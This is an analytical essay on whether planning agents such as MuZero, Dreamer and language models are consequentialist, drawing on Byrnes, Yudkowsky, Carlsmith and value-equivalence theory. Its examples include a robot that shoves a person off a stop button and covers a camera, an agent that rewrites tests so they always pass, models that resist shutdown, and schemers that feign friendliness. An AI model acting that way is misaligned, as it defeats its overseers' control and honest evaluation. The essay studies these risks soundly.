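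Byrnes illustrated reinforcement learning and planning in an early 2026 interview with Liron, the host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. Someone who avoids touching a stove after burning a hand on it has learned by reinforcement, while someone who puts on oven mitts to pick up a hot pot because they foresee the burn is planning. Byrnes calls both abilities consequentialist because both select actions for their results.

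His case for expecting ruthlessness, set out most directly in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, has six premises:

1. An AI that can run companies for years or invent new sciences must have some process for finding actions that work. (Capability)
2. Only two processes work at that level: imitating skilled people and choosing actions for their results. (Capability)
3. Imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people have already worked out. (Capability)
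4. The methods that choose actions for their results, reinforcement learning and model-based planning, look for whatever scores best on an objective, by any means available. (Planning and reward learning)
5. A powerful planner can find means that it has never tried, including ways to deceive or overpower people. (Planning)
6. The objective comes from a reward function, and nobody yet knows how to write one that makes a powerful agent care about people for their own sake. (Reward function)

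He concludes that such an AI will be ruthless unless somebody invents a way to prevent it. By "ruthless", he means indifferent to people's welfare except where it affects the AI's own goals. Byrnes (2026) repeated this expectation in June in *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*.

Liron described a toy model by Jaan Tallinn in which a robot moves boxes to a finish line while a person holds a stop button. The robot searches for the highest-scoring series of actions, without any learning, and finds that running over the person raises its score because nobody can then stop it.

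The same thing can happen to the warehouse robot. Suppose a person with a stop button halts half of its trips to the large parcel, and the robot could use one step to push the person out of the way. With a discount of 0.9, its options are:

- Go left for the small parcel: 2
- Go right and risk the stop button: 0.5 × 2.7 = 1.35
- Push the person away, then go right: 0.9² × 3 = 2.43

A planner whose model includes the person and the button will push the person, even if it has no dislike of people and has never pushed anyone before. A model-free robot would learn to do this only after pushing somebody during its trials.

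The designers could respond by subtracting 1 point whenever a camera records the robot pushing someone. Pushing is then worth 1.43, so the robot goes left for a return of 2. But if its model also includes the camera, and covering the lens takes one step, the robot can cover the lens, push the person and fetch the large parcel for a higher return of 0.9³ × 3, or about 2.19. Byrnes expects this pattern in general, and calls such algorithms "ruthless-ifiers" because they turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

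He thinks the usual way of designing rewards makes this hard to avoid. A "behaviorist" reward function, in his terms, scores an agent's visible behavior and not its thoughts, so it can't distinguish an honest agent from one that hides its dishonesty well. Learning about people doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that sees someone get ice cream after queueing learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but this gives it no reason to join the queue unless it already wants ice cream or wants to fit in. Similarly, an agent can learn exactly what people want and use that knowledge only to manipulate them.

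As evidence, Byrnes cites the experience of people who built reinforcement-learning agents and planners before language models became dominant. One program paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. An agent trained to write code that passes tests could get full marks by replacing the tests with ones that always pass. These cases show that rewards often fail to capture what designers want, but not that planning is to blame, since an agent can also find a loophole by trial and error.

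Byrnes has no objection to ruthless consequentialist AIs that play chess or design chips. A chess program ignores human welfare as completely as the robot does, but none of its moves affect anyone. His argument therefore depends on the future agent's model covering people and the things they use to control the agent, and doesn't imply that MuZero is dangerous.

Byrnes also uses "consequentialism" more broadly than Yudkowsky does. When a critic objected that real agents make mistakes, he replied that he meant the source of power behind a family of techniques, not a model of how an agent behaves. In this sense, all reinforcement learning draws on consequentialism, including the model-free warehouse robot that never forecasts what will happen to a parcel. Dreamer also qualifies, because its training selects actions for their imagined results. Yudkowsky's definition instead depends on whether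 the finished agent itself makes the forecasts and comparisons.

### Where language models fit

The premise that only two processes work depends on Byrnes's account of language models. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and it then outputs what it predicts. Byrnes calls this a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and thinks nothing in the brain works like it. For a person, hearing a word and saying it are different operations, because saying it requires moving the larynx. People also choose whom to imitate. They may take up skateboarding because someone they admire does it, or avoid it because someone they despise does. A pretrained model imitates without any such motive, so it picks up people's ordinary decency along with their skills.

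*Foom & Doom 2* attributes 99 percent of language models' competence to imitation. It illustrates this with partly invented odds that a model will produce a difficult proof: 1 in 10⁵⁰ before training, 0.1 percent after pretraining, 1 percent after training on human or AI feedback, and 30 percent after *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR). In RLVR, a model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, and training reinforces the successful ones.

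Pretraining multiplies the odds of finding the proof by 10⁴⁷, or about 156 doublings, and everything after it adds only about 8. Counted in doublings, imitation supplies about 95 percent of the improvement. But the last few doublings, most of which come from selection by results, turn a model that almost never finds the proof into one that finds it nearly a third of the time. Byrnes's figure for imitation therefore depends heavily on measuring competence by how unlikely it would be at random.

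He does think RLVR adds some consequentialism. He sorts a pretrained model's behaviour into niceness that lasts, niceness that would end once betrayal became advantageous, and a remainder of grumpy or incoherent behaviour. Training on human feedback removes much of the remainder, but it can't separate the two kinds of niceness because they look the same. RLVR then rewards success by any means, which he expects to favour the models that would betray people. He bases this partly on his general argument and partly on users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors. He grants that some early training environments had bugs that rewarded cheating, and that better ones should do less damage. His proportions for these three categories come from a schematic drawing, not measurements.

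One commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* objected that reinforcement learning is a growing part of language-model training, so older evidence for the dominance of imitation may no longer hold. Byrnes had said in the essay that several papers from 2025 support his view. In the interview with Liron, he said one finding was that a model trained with RLVR rarely reaches an answer the original model wouldn't find within about a thousand tries. He also acknowledged that researchers outside the labs may not be testing the latest methods.

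Another commenter asked whether Byrnes would change his mind if reinforcement learning came to dominate and the models still weren't ruthless. Byrnes answered that computing power is the wrong measure of dominance, because a long attempt at a problem may reveal only whether it succeeded. He said he would definitely be confused by a non-ruthless model trained with RLVR and no pretraining, and probably by one whose reasoning had become unrecognizable as any language. These answers make his view partly testable by experiment.

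Byrnes supports the claim that imitation can't go far enough by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world for thousands of years. People started with no textbooks and invented science and industry. He doubts that the models could do anything similar, since they would have to keep changing their weights to absorb new fields that have no human examples. Some process would also have to select which new ideas to keep. He expects errors to accumulate and make the models worse unless that selection is based on results, in which case he expects it to dilute the decency they learned from human text.

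Commenters suggested other possibilities, such as continuing to train a model's character while it learns, or having the model judge each change by the values it already has, as people often do. One commenter pointed out that people learn from many small surprises, which seems to be neither imitation nor a risky form of consequentialism. Byrnes replied to a similar challenge that he knew of no third approach that could plausibly reach superintelligence, and that many people would be working on it if there were one. His reply is a reason to take the two options seriously, but it doesn't rule out a mixture in which the values learned by imitation survive. One commenter thought this outcome was more than 50 percent likely, at least for AI short of superintelligence.

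### Why people plan without being ruthless

A commenter argued that an agent can be consequentialist without being ruthless, because people are consequentialist enough to build a civilization and yet aren't ruthless.

Byrnes agrees that it is possible. He thinks the brain runs on reinforcement learning and planning, but with an unusual reward function that makes people value company, approval and the welfare of their friends. He guesses that the genome encodes the part of this function responsible for compassion and norm-following in the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of readable code. An AI would need something comparable, and he is researching what that code should be. He says only that a solution "probably exists", because human kindness might also depend on growing up with a human body in a human community.

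Another commenter saw no need to copy the brain's solution. The commenter argued that people who exploited their friends whenever they could get away with it would lose them, so evolution favoured people who really cared. Developers could apply the same pressure to AI, with the advantage that they can see everything it does and examine its internal workings. Byrnes answered that evolution shaped the human reward function itself, whereas AI programmers normally write the reward function and training changes only what the agent learns from it. He added that a capable enough schemer can copy any friendly behaviour that benefits it. On that view, selecting for good behaviour can't favour sincere agents over schemers unless the overseers can read the agents' thoughts.

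His reply makes the argument depend less on planning and more on the reward function. If people are planners with an unusual reward function, then planning alone doesn't make an agent ruthless. It makes the agent better at getting whatever it wants, and the danger depends on what that is. Planners can still be called consequentialists, because the term as used in alignment covers a kind person who thinks ahead as well as a burglar who does.

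The view that a planning agent is a consequentialist requires several premises that MuZero and Dreamer call into question. One is that search is a reliable sign of consequentialism, as Yudkowsky's ranking of AlphaGo above people suggests. Another is that MuZero's predictions of reward and value count as forecasts of outcomes, although its hidden states need not represent anything a person would recognize. Dreamer must also remain a consequentialist after training, when it no longer looks ahead. The agent's preferences must concern future outcomes, not just the quantities its critic has learned to estimate. For Byrnes's warning to apply, the agent's model must also cover much more than a board or a video game, including the people who could switch the agent off.

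## Two views that separate consequentialism from planning

Some alignment writers call a system consequentialist if it keeps bringing about the same outcome when circumstances change, whether or not it plans. Nate Soares, who wrote a book on AI risk with Yudkowsky, takes this view, as does Yudkowsky in much of his writing since the Arbital entry. Other writers accept that capable AI systems will plan but think this is weak evidence of what the systems will pursue. They include the researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Dreamer counts as a consequentialist more easily on the first view, which doesn't require an agent to look ahead when it acts. MuZero's search is less informative on the second view, because the same search could serve almost any aim.

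### The same outcome from different starting points

Yudkowsky used a blender to explain to Scott Alexander that reliability doesn't make a system consequentialist. An ordinary blender turns apples into pulp every time if somebody puts them in the jug and presses the button. If the apples are still in a cupboard, the blender does nothing. A different machine might end up with blended apples anyway, by opening the cupboard or plugging itself back in. Its actions would vary from case to case, but the outcome would stay the same. An observer could notice this pattern without looking inside the machine, and it suggests that something is selecting the actions for their results.

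Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed consequentialism in a chatroom in September 2021, with Soares as moderator. Yudkowsky argued that because a person manages to get food in different environments, something inside them must be effectively searching for movements that end in food. In a 2023 post, Soares wrote that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He uses the phrase without implying anything about the AI's feelings or internal design. Soares expects such wanting to come with the ability to finish long tasks, because long tasks keep producing new obstacles.

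In his notes on the 2021 discussion, Soares applied the same test to plans. A plan for founding a start-up that would make almost anyone who followed it rich would have to include ways of spotting what competitors do and responding to it. Soares described such a plan as funnelling history into a narrow band, since it leads from many different situations to one kind of outcome. He worries because the plan must include ways of getting back on course, and these could serve almost any target. He also thought it made no difference whether the plan came from a person, an AI or a time machine. In his summary of Yudkowsky's view, the consequentialism is in the plan rather than in the thinking that produced it.

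Soares compared a good plan to a laser, whose light waves all travel in step. A plan that trades five oranges for two apples and then two apples for four oranges loses an orange for nothing. The more a plan avoids undoing its own work like this, the more it looks as though one consistent preference governs it, though the comparison doesn't specify what that preference is for.

A commenter on the discussion asked what exactly gets funnelled. History happens only once, so a plan can narrow it only relative to other things that might have happened. These alternatives could be ones an outside observer has in mind, such as the other places where the apples might have been, or ones the system itself represents and rejects, such as branches of MuZero's search tree. Which alternatives count affects whether a system passes. A thermostat brings a room to 20 degrees from any ordinary temperature, so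 it passes if the observer considers only ordinary temperatures, but fails if the observer also considers a cut wire or a window left open in January.

The commenter suggested calling anything that passes the observer's test an "outcome pump" and keeping "consequentialist" for systems that do their own predicting and choosing, or did so earlier in their history. This leaves open whether every outcome pump is a consequentialist, and the commenter thought fires and black holes might be exceptions. Yudkowsky replied that he would rather drop the commenter's notion of "consequentialist" and talk about powerful outcome pumps, leaving how they work until later.

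### Yudkowsky's two tests

That reply is hard to reconcile with the Arbital entry, which requires an explicit model and explicit forecasts. The two tests can classify the same animal differently. The Arbital entry counts a rat that repeats a familiar route through a maze as pseudoconsequentialist. But in his discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky called a cat hunting a mouse "a baby consequentialist", partly because it gets similar results as its surroundings vary. He then explained that much of what the cat does is look up patterns. When it misses a mouse, small parts of its brain adjust, and it uses the adjusted patterns next time. The patterns all direct the cat towards catching mice because of how they arose, even when no part of its brain is running a search.

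A hunting cat faces more variety than a rat in one maze, and Yudkowsky thought its brain probably did some searching. But a system could meet either test without the other. If the model-free warehouse robot trained on thousands of layouts and stored a good action for every position in each, it would fetch the large parcel from anywhere without forecasting anything. A planner with a bad model could forecast and carefully compare every option and still hit a wall. It would meet Arbital's definition, but its behaviour would not show that it was steering towards any outcome.

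In his most extreme example, Yudkowsky asks people to picture the paperclip maximizer as a broken time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. The machine has no mind and forecasts nothing, but he still regards its outputs as consequentialist and dangerous. He says it is a fact about the world, not about the machine, that killing its programmers would lead to more paperclips.

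Checking whether a system makes explicit forecasts is more useful for predicting what will happen after an untried change, such as an emptied shelf. The system's behaviour shows how much it already achieves, which can be a matter of degree. Dreamer 4, for example, steers towards iron pickaxes much more effectively than towards diamonds.

### Plans that nobody has carried out

If the consequentialism is in the plan, it should be there before anyone acts on the plan. Ngo tested this by imagining a system that receives a goal and a description of a real or hypothetical situation, and outputs a plan that would achieve the goal in that situation. Ngo would say this system does consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist, because it doesn't choose its output as a way of achieving anything.

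Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and that such a system might be somewhat safer. But he said that if somebody described the actual world to it, it would produce a plan for that world without any change to its internals. Soares pointed out that describing a plan isn't the same as executing it. Yudkowsky accepted this, but thought the system was only one line of code away from executing its plans.

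*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* gives a fuller version of the argument, in which the blogger Raemon paraphrases a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. In the example, someone asks an honest AI for a plan to cure cancer. Wentworth imagines ranking every possible plan by how likely it is to work. Most would fail, and most of those that would succeed involve acquiring resources, since resources help with nearly everything. Most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, because a plan that respects human values has to satisfy many more conditions than one that merely works.

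At this point no agent has chosen or done anything. Wentworth thinks the problem is the difficulty of finding a powerful plan that is also harmless, though people look for it in the AI that makes decisions. Raemon objects that a researcher who tried to read the plans and throw out the bad ones would have to recognize a bad plan on sight, and might have to read a huge number before reaching a good one.

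One commenter replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument keeps the same structure each time, but it clearly fails for chess, because programs beat grandmasters without acquiring anything. Its structure alone therefore can't show whether it holds for curing cancer. Another commenter proposed that the danger grows with a task's difficulty and its entanglement with the real world. The first commenter found this sensible but asked why the danger should begin at the difficulty of curing cancer and not at half or ten times that difficulty.

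Part of the answer may be that the plans MuZero searches over in chess consist only of moves on the board, while a search for cancer cures could not so easily leave out people, money and laboratories.

Another weakness of counting plans is that an AI won't pick one at random from Wentworth's list. It will generate plans by a process that training has shaped, and that process may favour harmless plans even if they are rare. The count shows that an effective plan isn't necessarily harmless, but it can't show how often a particular trained system would propose a harmful one.

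### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues turned a behavioural test into a number in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). *Maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) is the amount by which assuming that a system has a certain goal improves predictions of what it does. The calculation has four steps:

1. Write down a causal model of the situations the system can face, what it observes in each and what its actions lead to.
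2. Choose a candidate goal, in the form of a utility function over outcomes.
3. For every level of success that is possible, find the most random policy that achieves it on average. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and choosing the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and how well it does.
4. Find which of these policies best predicts the system's real actions, and compare it with a guess that treats every action as equally likely.

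For a single decision with n possible actions, the score is

MEG = max over π* of E[log₂ π*(a | o) − log₂(1/n)]

Here o is what the system observes, a is the action it takes, and π* is one of the policies from step 3. E is the average over the system's real behaviour. If there are several decisions, their terms are added together. If the goal is unknown, the researcher can try a set of candidate goals and keep the highest score.

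Suppose both warehouse shelves are now one step away. Each morning somebody puts the large parcel on one of them at random, where the robot's camera can see it. The robot goes to the large parcel on 90 percent of mornings. With large parcels as the candidate goal, the best-fitting policy also picks the large parcel 90 percent of the time, so the score is

0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

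A robot that never missed would score 1 bit, the maximum for two actions. One that chose by coin toss would score 0. So would a robot that went right every morning, because knowing where the large parcel is doesn't help to predict where that robot will go. Like the ordinary blender, it is perfectly reliable but doesn't respond to the outcome in question.

The robot that always goes right would score 1 bit if the candidate goal were to stand at the right-hand shelf, so the score depends heavily on the choice of goal. If any goal were allowed, including "do exactly what this robot does", every system could get a perfect score (Shah makes a related point about utility functions over whole universe-histories). MacDermott and colleagues reduce the problem by letting researchers define the goal over variables that exclude the system's own actions. They also prove that rescaling the utility function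 doesn't change the score, and that the score is zero for anything the system can't influence, such as the weather.

MEG doesn't distinguish planners from non-planners. A robot that searches, one trained inside a model and one that reads its action from a table all get the same score if they act alike. Their scores can differ only if the causal model includes situations where they act differently, such as the days after somebody empties a shelf. The person doing the measuring chooses which situations to include, as in the observer's version of funnelling.

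So far, the evidence that MEG is practical comes from small experiments on *Markov decision processes*, the standard formal model of states, actions and rewards in reinforcement learning. MEG currently considers only behaviour, so it could show how well MuZero's moves fit the goal of winning, but not whether MuZero forecasts a win. MacDermott and colleagues hope to extend the measure to goals defined over a neural network's hidden states.

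### Planners with other kinds of aim

People who call planning a technique agree that a planner needs some way to score its plans, but they deny that the score has to measure how the world turns out. Shah and Yudkowsky discussed this in November 2021, when Shah was summarizing Yudkowsky's debate with Ngo for a newsletter. Shah credited Ngo with the idea that a system could plan effectively towards ends that are properties of the plans themselves, such as deference to a human user. Ngo adjusted the wording to say that the system would primarily aim for plans with certain properties, and that these wouldn't be *only* about outcomes.

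In the warehouse example with the stop button, the robot got the highest score by pushing a person out of the way. Suppose the designers instead gave a score of zero to any plan with a step that went against the operator's instructions. The robot could search just as far ahead, using the same model, and it would reject the push. So you couldn't work out which scoring rule the robot uses just from knowing that it searches.

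Ngo thought training could produce the second kind of planner. In his discussion with Yudkowsky, he suggested that an AI could as plausibly have the rough goal of being obedient as of making paperclips. If the training data mostly rewarded obedience, he expected the resulting drive to be about as strong as the human survival instinct. People can override that instinct too, but he considered a drive that strong a good starting point. He also thought human ambition came in large part from evolution, which rewarded seeking power within a tribe, whereas a network trained on mathematics gets no such reward.

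Yudkowsky answered by asking why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. The world is complicated, so even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour, and a system that searches can work out that behaviour as it goes. Rules that produced the same behaviour would have to cover every case in advance. Ngo agreed that rules can't replace consequentialism altogether. He limited his claim to an agent's high-level goals, which leaves room for ordinary planning at lower levels.

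Shah accepts more of Yudkowsky's argument than Ngo does. He agrees that plans with a large impact require consequentialist reasoning, that people will build AI capable of it, and that this reasoning is a major source of danger. But he considers it dangerous only if it has a bad aim, and he thinks there is a non-trivial chance that the aim will be good enough without much special effort. He also argues that partial measures give people more time. If an AI only states its plans, it can't cause a catastrophe until the plans are too complicated for the people carrying them out to foresee the consequences.

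Carlsmith developed the point about motives in a 2025 essay, written shortly before he took a job at Anthropic. He was responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts that current training methods will give AI systems strange and inhuman drives. Carlsmith finds this quite plausible, and he accepts that optimizing extremely hard for slightly wrong long-term values would leave a world with almost nothing people care about. But he argues that nobody needs to build an AI with such values. He thinks developers should aim for AI that follows instructions safely, which depends mostly on its motives about actions.

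An agent with a motive against lying checks whether what it is about to say is a lie. If so, it stays silent, even if it can predict that its silence will lead it to tell five lies later. It isn't trying to minimize the number of lies in the world, or even the number it tells. Carlsmith wants AI to treat instructions the same way. An AI told to shut down should do so, even though it will then never follow another instruction, because it isn't trying to maximize how many instructions it follows over time.

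Such an AI would still plan. If it were told to make a company profitable over five years, it would forecast, compare options and work around obstacles. It would do these things to follow the instruction, not because it valued profit for its own sake. A copy with different instructions might not plan at all. Carlsmith thinks companies have good reason to want this kind of AI, and much less reason to want one that optimizes all future galaxies.

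Yudkowsky has long argued that an agent without a consistent utility function will waste resources, as in the trade of oranges and apples, and that powerful AI will therefore have one. Carlsmith doubts that the argument supports this conclusion. An agent that refuses to lie can have consistent preferences at every moment, even if they change from one moment to the next. And where inconsistency does waste resources, the waste may be too small to matter.

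He worries more about a practical problem. If an AI is trying hard to reach an outcome and a rule forbids the best route, it will look for the next best route that the rule doesn't cover. Alignment writers call this the *nearest unblocked neighbor* problem. For example, a robot forbidden to push people could instead keep them from its stop button by parking a crate in front of it. Carlsmith replies that developers can also limit the AI's options, and that the AI will seek power only if the appeal of power outweighs both its dislike of the means and its fear of failing. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that taking over would have almost no downside for the AI. Even so, he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such restraint in AI that has strange drives and is smarter than people.

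Carlsmith draws some comfort from how language models had behaved by 2025. They sometimes deceived people or resisted shutdown, but mostly for reasons a person can recognize, such as finishing the task. Their behavior so far counts against the prediction of alien goals. It is weaker evidence against consequentialism, because a system that resists shutdown to finish its task is overcoming an obstacle to an outcome, which is what Soares means by wanting.

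In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also appeals to experience with language models. He thinks pessimists mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. The argument relies, he writes, on a hidden assumption that AI systems have one narrow goal and pursue it in "a clean, consequentialist manner". He says Anthropic's researchers have found their models to be far more psychologically complex, and cites their work on the personas a model can adopt. He still thinks power-seeking is a real risk, but prefers a more moderate argument for that view.

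Readers of the essay disagreed about how much this shows. One defended Amodei by comparing two coding agents. The first searches for the actions that would make the software most likely to get written, and finds that seizing power is among them. The second has learned to write code, and could understand the argument for seizing power without being moved to act on it, as a person might. A critic answered that power is useful for almost any goal, whatever today's models are like, and that somebody could build a stronger system without that restraint. Amodei's evidence comes from his own company and concerns existing models. It shows that capable AI need not be single-minded, but it can't establish what more powerful systems will be like.

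### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky thinks that people who focus on motives miss where the danger comes from. When Ngo asked him why a planning system couldn't be non-consequentialist about the plans it outputs, Yudkowsky said this was like asking for "nonwet water". He argues that a plan is a path through time to some outcome, so any system that produces good plans is doing consequentialist work.

Yudkowsky made the same objection to Shah's summary, which said he thought it plausible but unlikely that a narrow AI could safely do alignment research better than people. In their emails, he said it wasn't plausible at all, because the work itself is dangerous however the system does it. He argued that if an AI only writes plans for people to carry out, the plans are either too weak to matter, in which case the AI might as well be a rock, or powerful enough to change the world.

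Yudkowsky cares more about how hard a plan is to find than about how long it is. He offered Ngo an example of a perfectly safe planner, a one-line program that prints an instruction to save the world. A plan that would actually save the world is hard to find, and finding it requires understanding a great deal about how the world works. Ngo asked whether training could get a system to spend 99 percent of its effort on the problem and only 1 percent on manipulating the people involved. Yudkowsky answered that an AI able to design tiny self-building machines would be lethal if it spent 1 percent of its thinking on how to kill its operators.

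This works well against the idea that a plan is safe because the AI doesn't carry it out. It works less well against Carlsmith, who describes an AI that could find powerful plans and reject the harmful ones. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know how to build such a mind and that training wouldn't produce one by default, though he doesn't claim it is impossible. He compares building one to training a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. The two skills are so similar that a system that learns one normally learns the other.

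Ngo replied that a system can have a little of a skill or a lot of it, depending on its training. He asked how designing those tiny machines differs from predicting how proteins fold, which DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 already did without endangering anyone. Yudkowsky said this might be a crux. He thought a successor to AlphaFold might do both tasks safely if they needed the same kind of thinking, but he didn't believe they did.

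He also expected the dangerous systems to have a setting that can be increased to make them more powerful. MuZero has one, its search depth, but he noted in 2021 that GPT-3 did not. Reasoning models, which came later, have something similar because they can work longer on a hard problem.

### Where the three views part

The table applies each view to the same three kinds of agent. Most entries are inferences from the views, not verdicts their supporters have given.

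| | A planning agent is a consequentialist | Consequentialism is a pattern of behaviour | Planning is a technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides the matter | Whether the agent forecasts and compares outcomes (for Byrnes, selection by results during training is enough) | Whether it reaches the same outcome from varied starts and despite obstacles | What its motives concern, which its search doesn't reveal |
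| MuZero | A consequentialist within its game, because it searches before every move | A consequentialist within its game, but so is an equally strong player that never searches | A planner that would search just as well for a different score |
| Dreamer | Yes for Byrnes; doubtful under Yudkowsky's definition, since the trained agent doesn't look ahead | Yes, to the extent that it succeeds in varied conditions | Its aims depend on its training, whether or not it looks ahead |
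| A language-model agent | Mostly an imitator, and more consequentialist as training by results grows | Yes, if it keeps finishing tasks when something gets in the way | It may pursue an outcome only because its instructions say so |
| Most useful test | Look for forecasts inside the agent | Change the starting point or add an obstacle | Make an instruction conflict with the outcome |
| Main source of danger | A powerful search with a bad objective | Any plan effective enough to steer events | A motive for power that outweighs the agent's restraint |

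## Whether a model that predicts only value still predicts outcomes

MuZero is trained to predict only reward, value and the actions its search chooses. It's unclear whether "this move is worth 2.7" is a forecast of an outcome, as Yudkowsky's definition requires, or only a score. Reinforcement-learning theorists have worked out what such a model must get right and how much else it can get wrong without reducing the agent's reward.

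### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that a network has limited capacity. If an agent will use its model only to work out values, they argue, the model should match the environment in those calculations and can ignore the rest. The basic calculation is the *Bellman update*. For a given policy, it is

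Tv(s) = E[ r + γ · v(s′) ]

Here v is any function that gives each state a number, r is the next reward and s′ is the next state. E is the average over the actions the policy might take and the states they might lead to. Repeating the update turns any starting numbers into the policy's true value function. For the warehouse robot that always goes right, if every state begins with a value of 0, the first update gives the halfway point a value of 3, and the second gives the start a value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7.

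A learned model has its own version of the update, T̂, which uses the model's rewards and next states in place of the real ones. The model is *value equivalent* to the environment for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if

T̂v = Tv for every policy in Π and every function v in V

The condition depends on the next state only through v(s′), the number that a function v in V assigns to it. A model can therefore predict the wrong next state and still satisfy the condition, as long as every function in V assigns the wrong state the same number as the right one.

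### A vase that the reward ignores

Suppose the robot can reach a shelf by two routes. Both give a reward of 0 on the first step and 10 on the second, so with a discount of 0.9 both are worth 9. On the right-hand route, the robot knocks over a vase during the first step, but the reward doesn't depend on the vase. This environment has five states: the start, halfway with the vase whole or broken, and the shelf with the vase whole or broken.

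Another model could merge the routes, so that going left and going right both lead to the halfway point with the whole vase. It gives that point a value of 10 and the start a value of 9, which is correct for every policy, including one that picks a route by coin toss. A planner with this model gets as much reward as a planner with a perfect one, but the model can't represent that going right breaks the vase.

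Adding one function to V would expose the mistake. Let b be 1 for any state with a broken vase and 0 for all others. In the real environment, the Bellman update of b at the start is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for a policy that goes right. In the merged model it is 0, so the model is no longer value equivalent. The functions in V determine which facts the model has to capture, and if V contains only the robot's own values, the model doesn't have to capture whether the vase is broken.

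The omission causes a problem when the designers change the reward. Suppose they lower the reward at the shelf from 10 to 6 if the vase is broken when the robot arrives. The right-hand route is now worth 5.4, and the left-hand one is still worth 9. If the designers retrain only the reward predictor, the merged model has a single halfway point, so it can make only one prediction of the reward that follows. With half the trips going each way, that prediction settles at 8, which makes both routes worth 7.2. Because the routes tie, the network's move probabilities determine which one the robot takes. If they favor the right-hand route, the robot will keep taking it, and each trip will be worth 3.6 less than if it had gone left.

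The timing of the penalty matters. If the designers subtracted the points at the moment the vase fell, the reward predictor could attach the penalty to the action of moving to the right from the start. The robot would then avoid the vase without representing it, so avoiding vases isn't enough to show that a model represents them.

MuZero is slightly more constrained than this example suggests, because it also has to predict the search's choices. If the search chose different next moves at the two halfway points, merging them would give the wrong move probabilities for at least one.

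### Adding policies and functions

Every policy added to Π and every function added to V is another condition, so the set of acceptable models can only shrink or stay the same. Grimm and colleagues put a limit on how much of it can remain. If the rewards are already correct, and the environment has |S| states and |A| actions, the number of dimensions in which an acceptable model can still vary is at most

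|S| × (|S| × |A| − m × k)

where m is the number of independent policies and k the number of independent functions. (A function that is a weighted sum of others in the set isn't independent, and adds no new condition.) With its five states and two actions, the vase environment leaves a model 40 numbers to choose freely before any conditions apply. Two policies, "always left" and "always right", together with three functions leave at most 20 dimensions. With five functions the limit is 0, and only the true model passes. If the network is too small to hold the true model, no model passes at all.

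A designer with a small network therefore has a reason to keep V small. Grimm and colleagues limited the capacity of their models and compared training for value equivalence with the usual training to predict the next state. The tasks were navigating a grid of four rooms, catching a falling ball, and balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, and in the rooms and ball tasks their advantage was largest when capacity was most limited. Grimm and colleagues also proved that training to predict the next state can miss a model that would have given perfect values, even when the network could have represented it.

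### Proper value equivalence and MuZero's loss

Using every possible function forces the model to match the environment exactly, so it can't be any simpler than the environment. In *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues removed the need to choose functions. They require only that every policy in Π have the same value function in the model as in the environment, so intermediate calculations can differ.

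Many models can satisfy this condition even if Π contains every policy. The merged model of the vase is one of them, since no policy's value depends on the vase. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that if a state has two parts, x and y, and values depend only on x, then the model can give y any behaviour. Their example of y is the background of an image. They also prove that the best policy in any such model is the best policy in the real environment, provided Π contains all the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. If even one is missing, the guarantee fails, because the missing policy might be the only best one.

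Besides leaving out the background, these models can predict moves that are impossible in the real environment. Grimm and colleagues sampled one such model of the four-room grid and followed the best policy through it. The simulated agent made many diagonal moves, which the real grid doesn't allow, yet every policy had the right value because the errors balanced out. Someone who used this model to predict where the agent would be in three steps could easily get a wrong answer.

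They connect the theory to MuZero with an inequality:

C × (average MuZero loss) ≥ (proper value-equivalence error)²

C is a positive constant. The proof starts from the fact that the average of a squared error is at least the square of the average error, so MuZero's loss limits how far the model's expected rewards and values can be from the real ones. Those differences, together with the error in the value estimate, then limit how far the model can be from proper value equivalence. The proof simplifies MuZero by using squared errors and replacing the search's value estimates with the network's. It also assumes that the value errors aren't concentrated in a few rarely visited states.

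The error on the right-hand side covers only the policy that collected the training data, while the guarantee of optimal planning requires covering all deterministic policies. Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by storing past policies with their value functions and training the model to match those too. This brought a small improvement across 57 Atari games. The theory therefore explains why MuZero's model should be accurate about what the agent already does, but gives much less reason to trust it about anything else.

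### How well the model judges unfamiliar behaviour

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured the difference between the discounted rewards that a series of actions would really bring and those that MuZero's learned model predicted, starting from states the agents reached in play. The experiments trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft in a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. The comparison excluded the value network, so any error came from the learned model.

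For the agent's own behaviour, the errors were close to zero over short stretches but grew steadily up to the length used in training, which was ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. Jinke He and colleagues conclude that the models aren't fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced the models' training data.

They then tested every possible series of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games. Cart Pole's only actions are left and right, so this meant 256 series from each state. The less likely the agent was to take a series, the less accurately the model judged its value. Models saved early in training also made large errors when evaluating the policies the same agents learned later, except in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for a difference to show. An agent can't discover a better policy just by searching more if its model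 underrates that policy.

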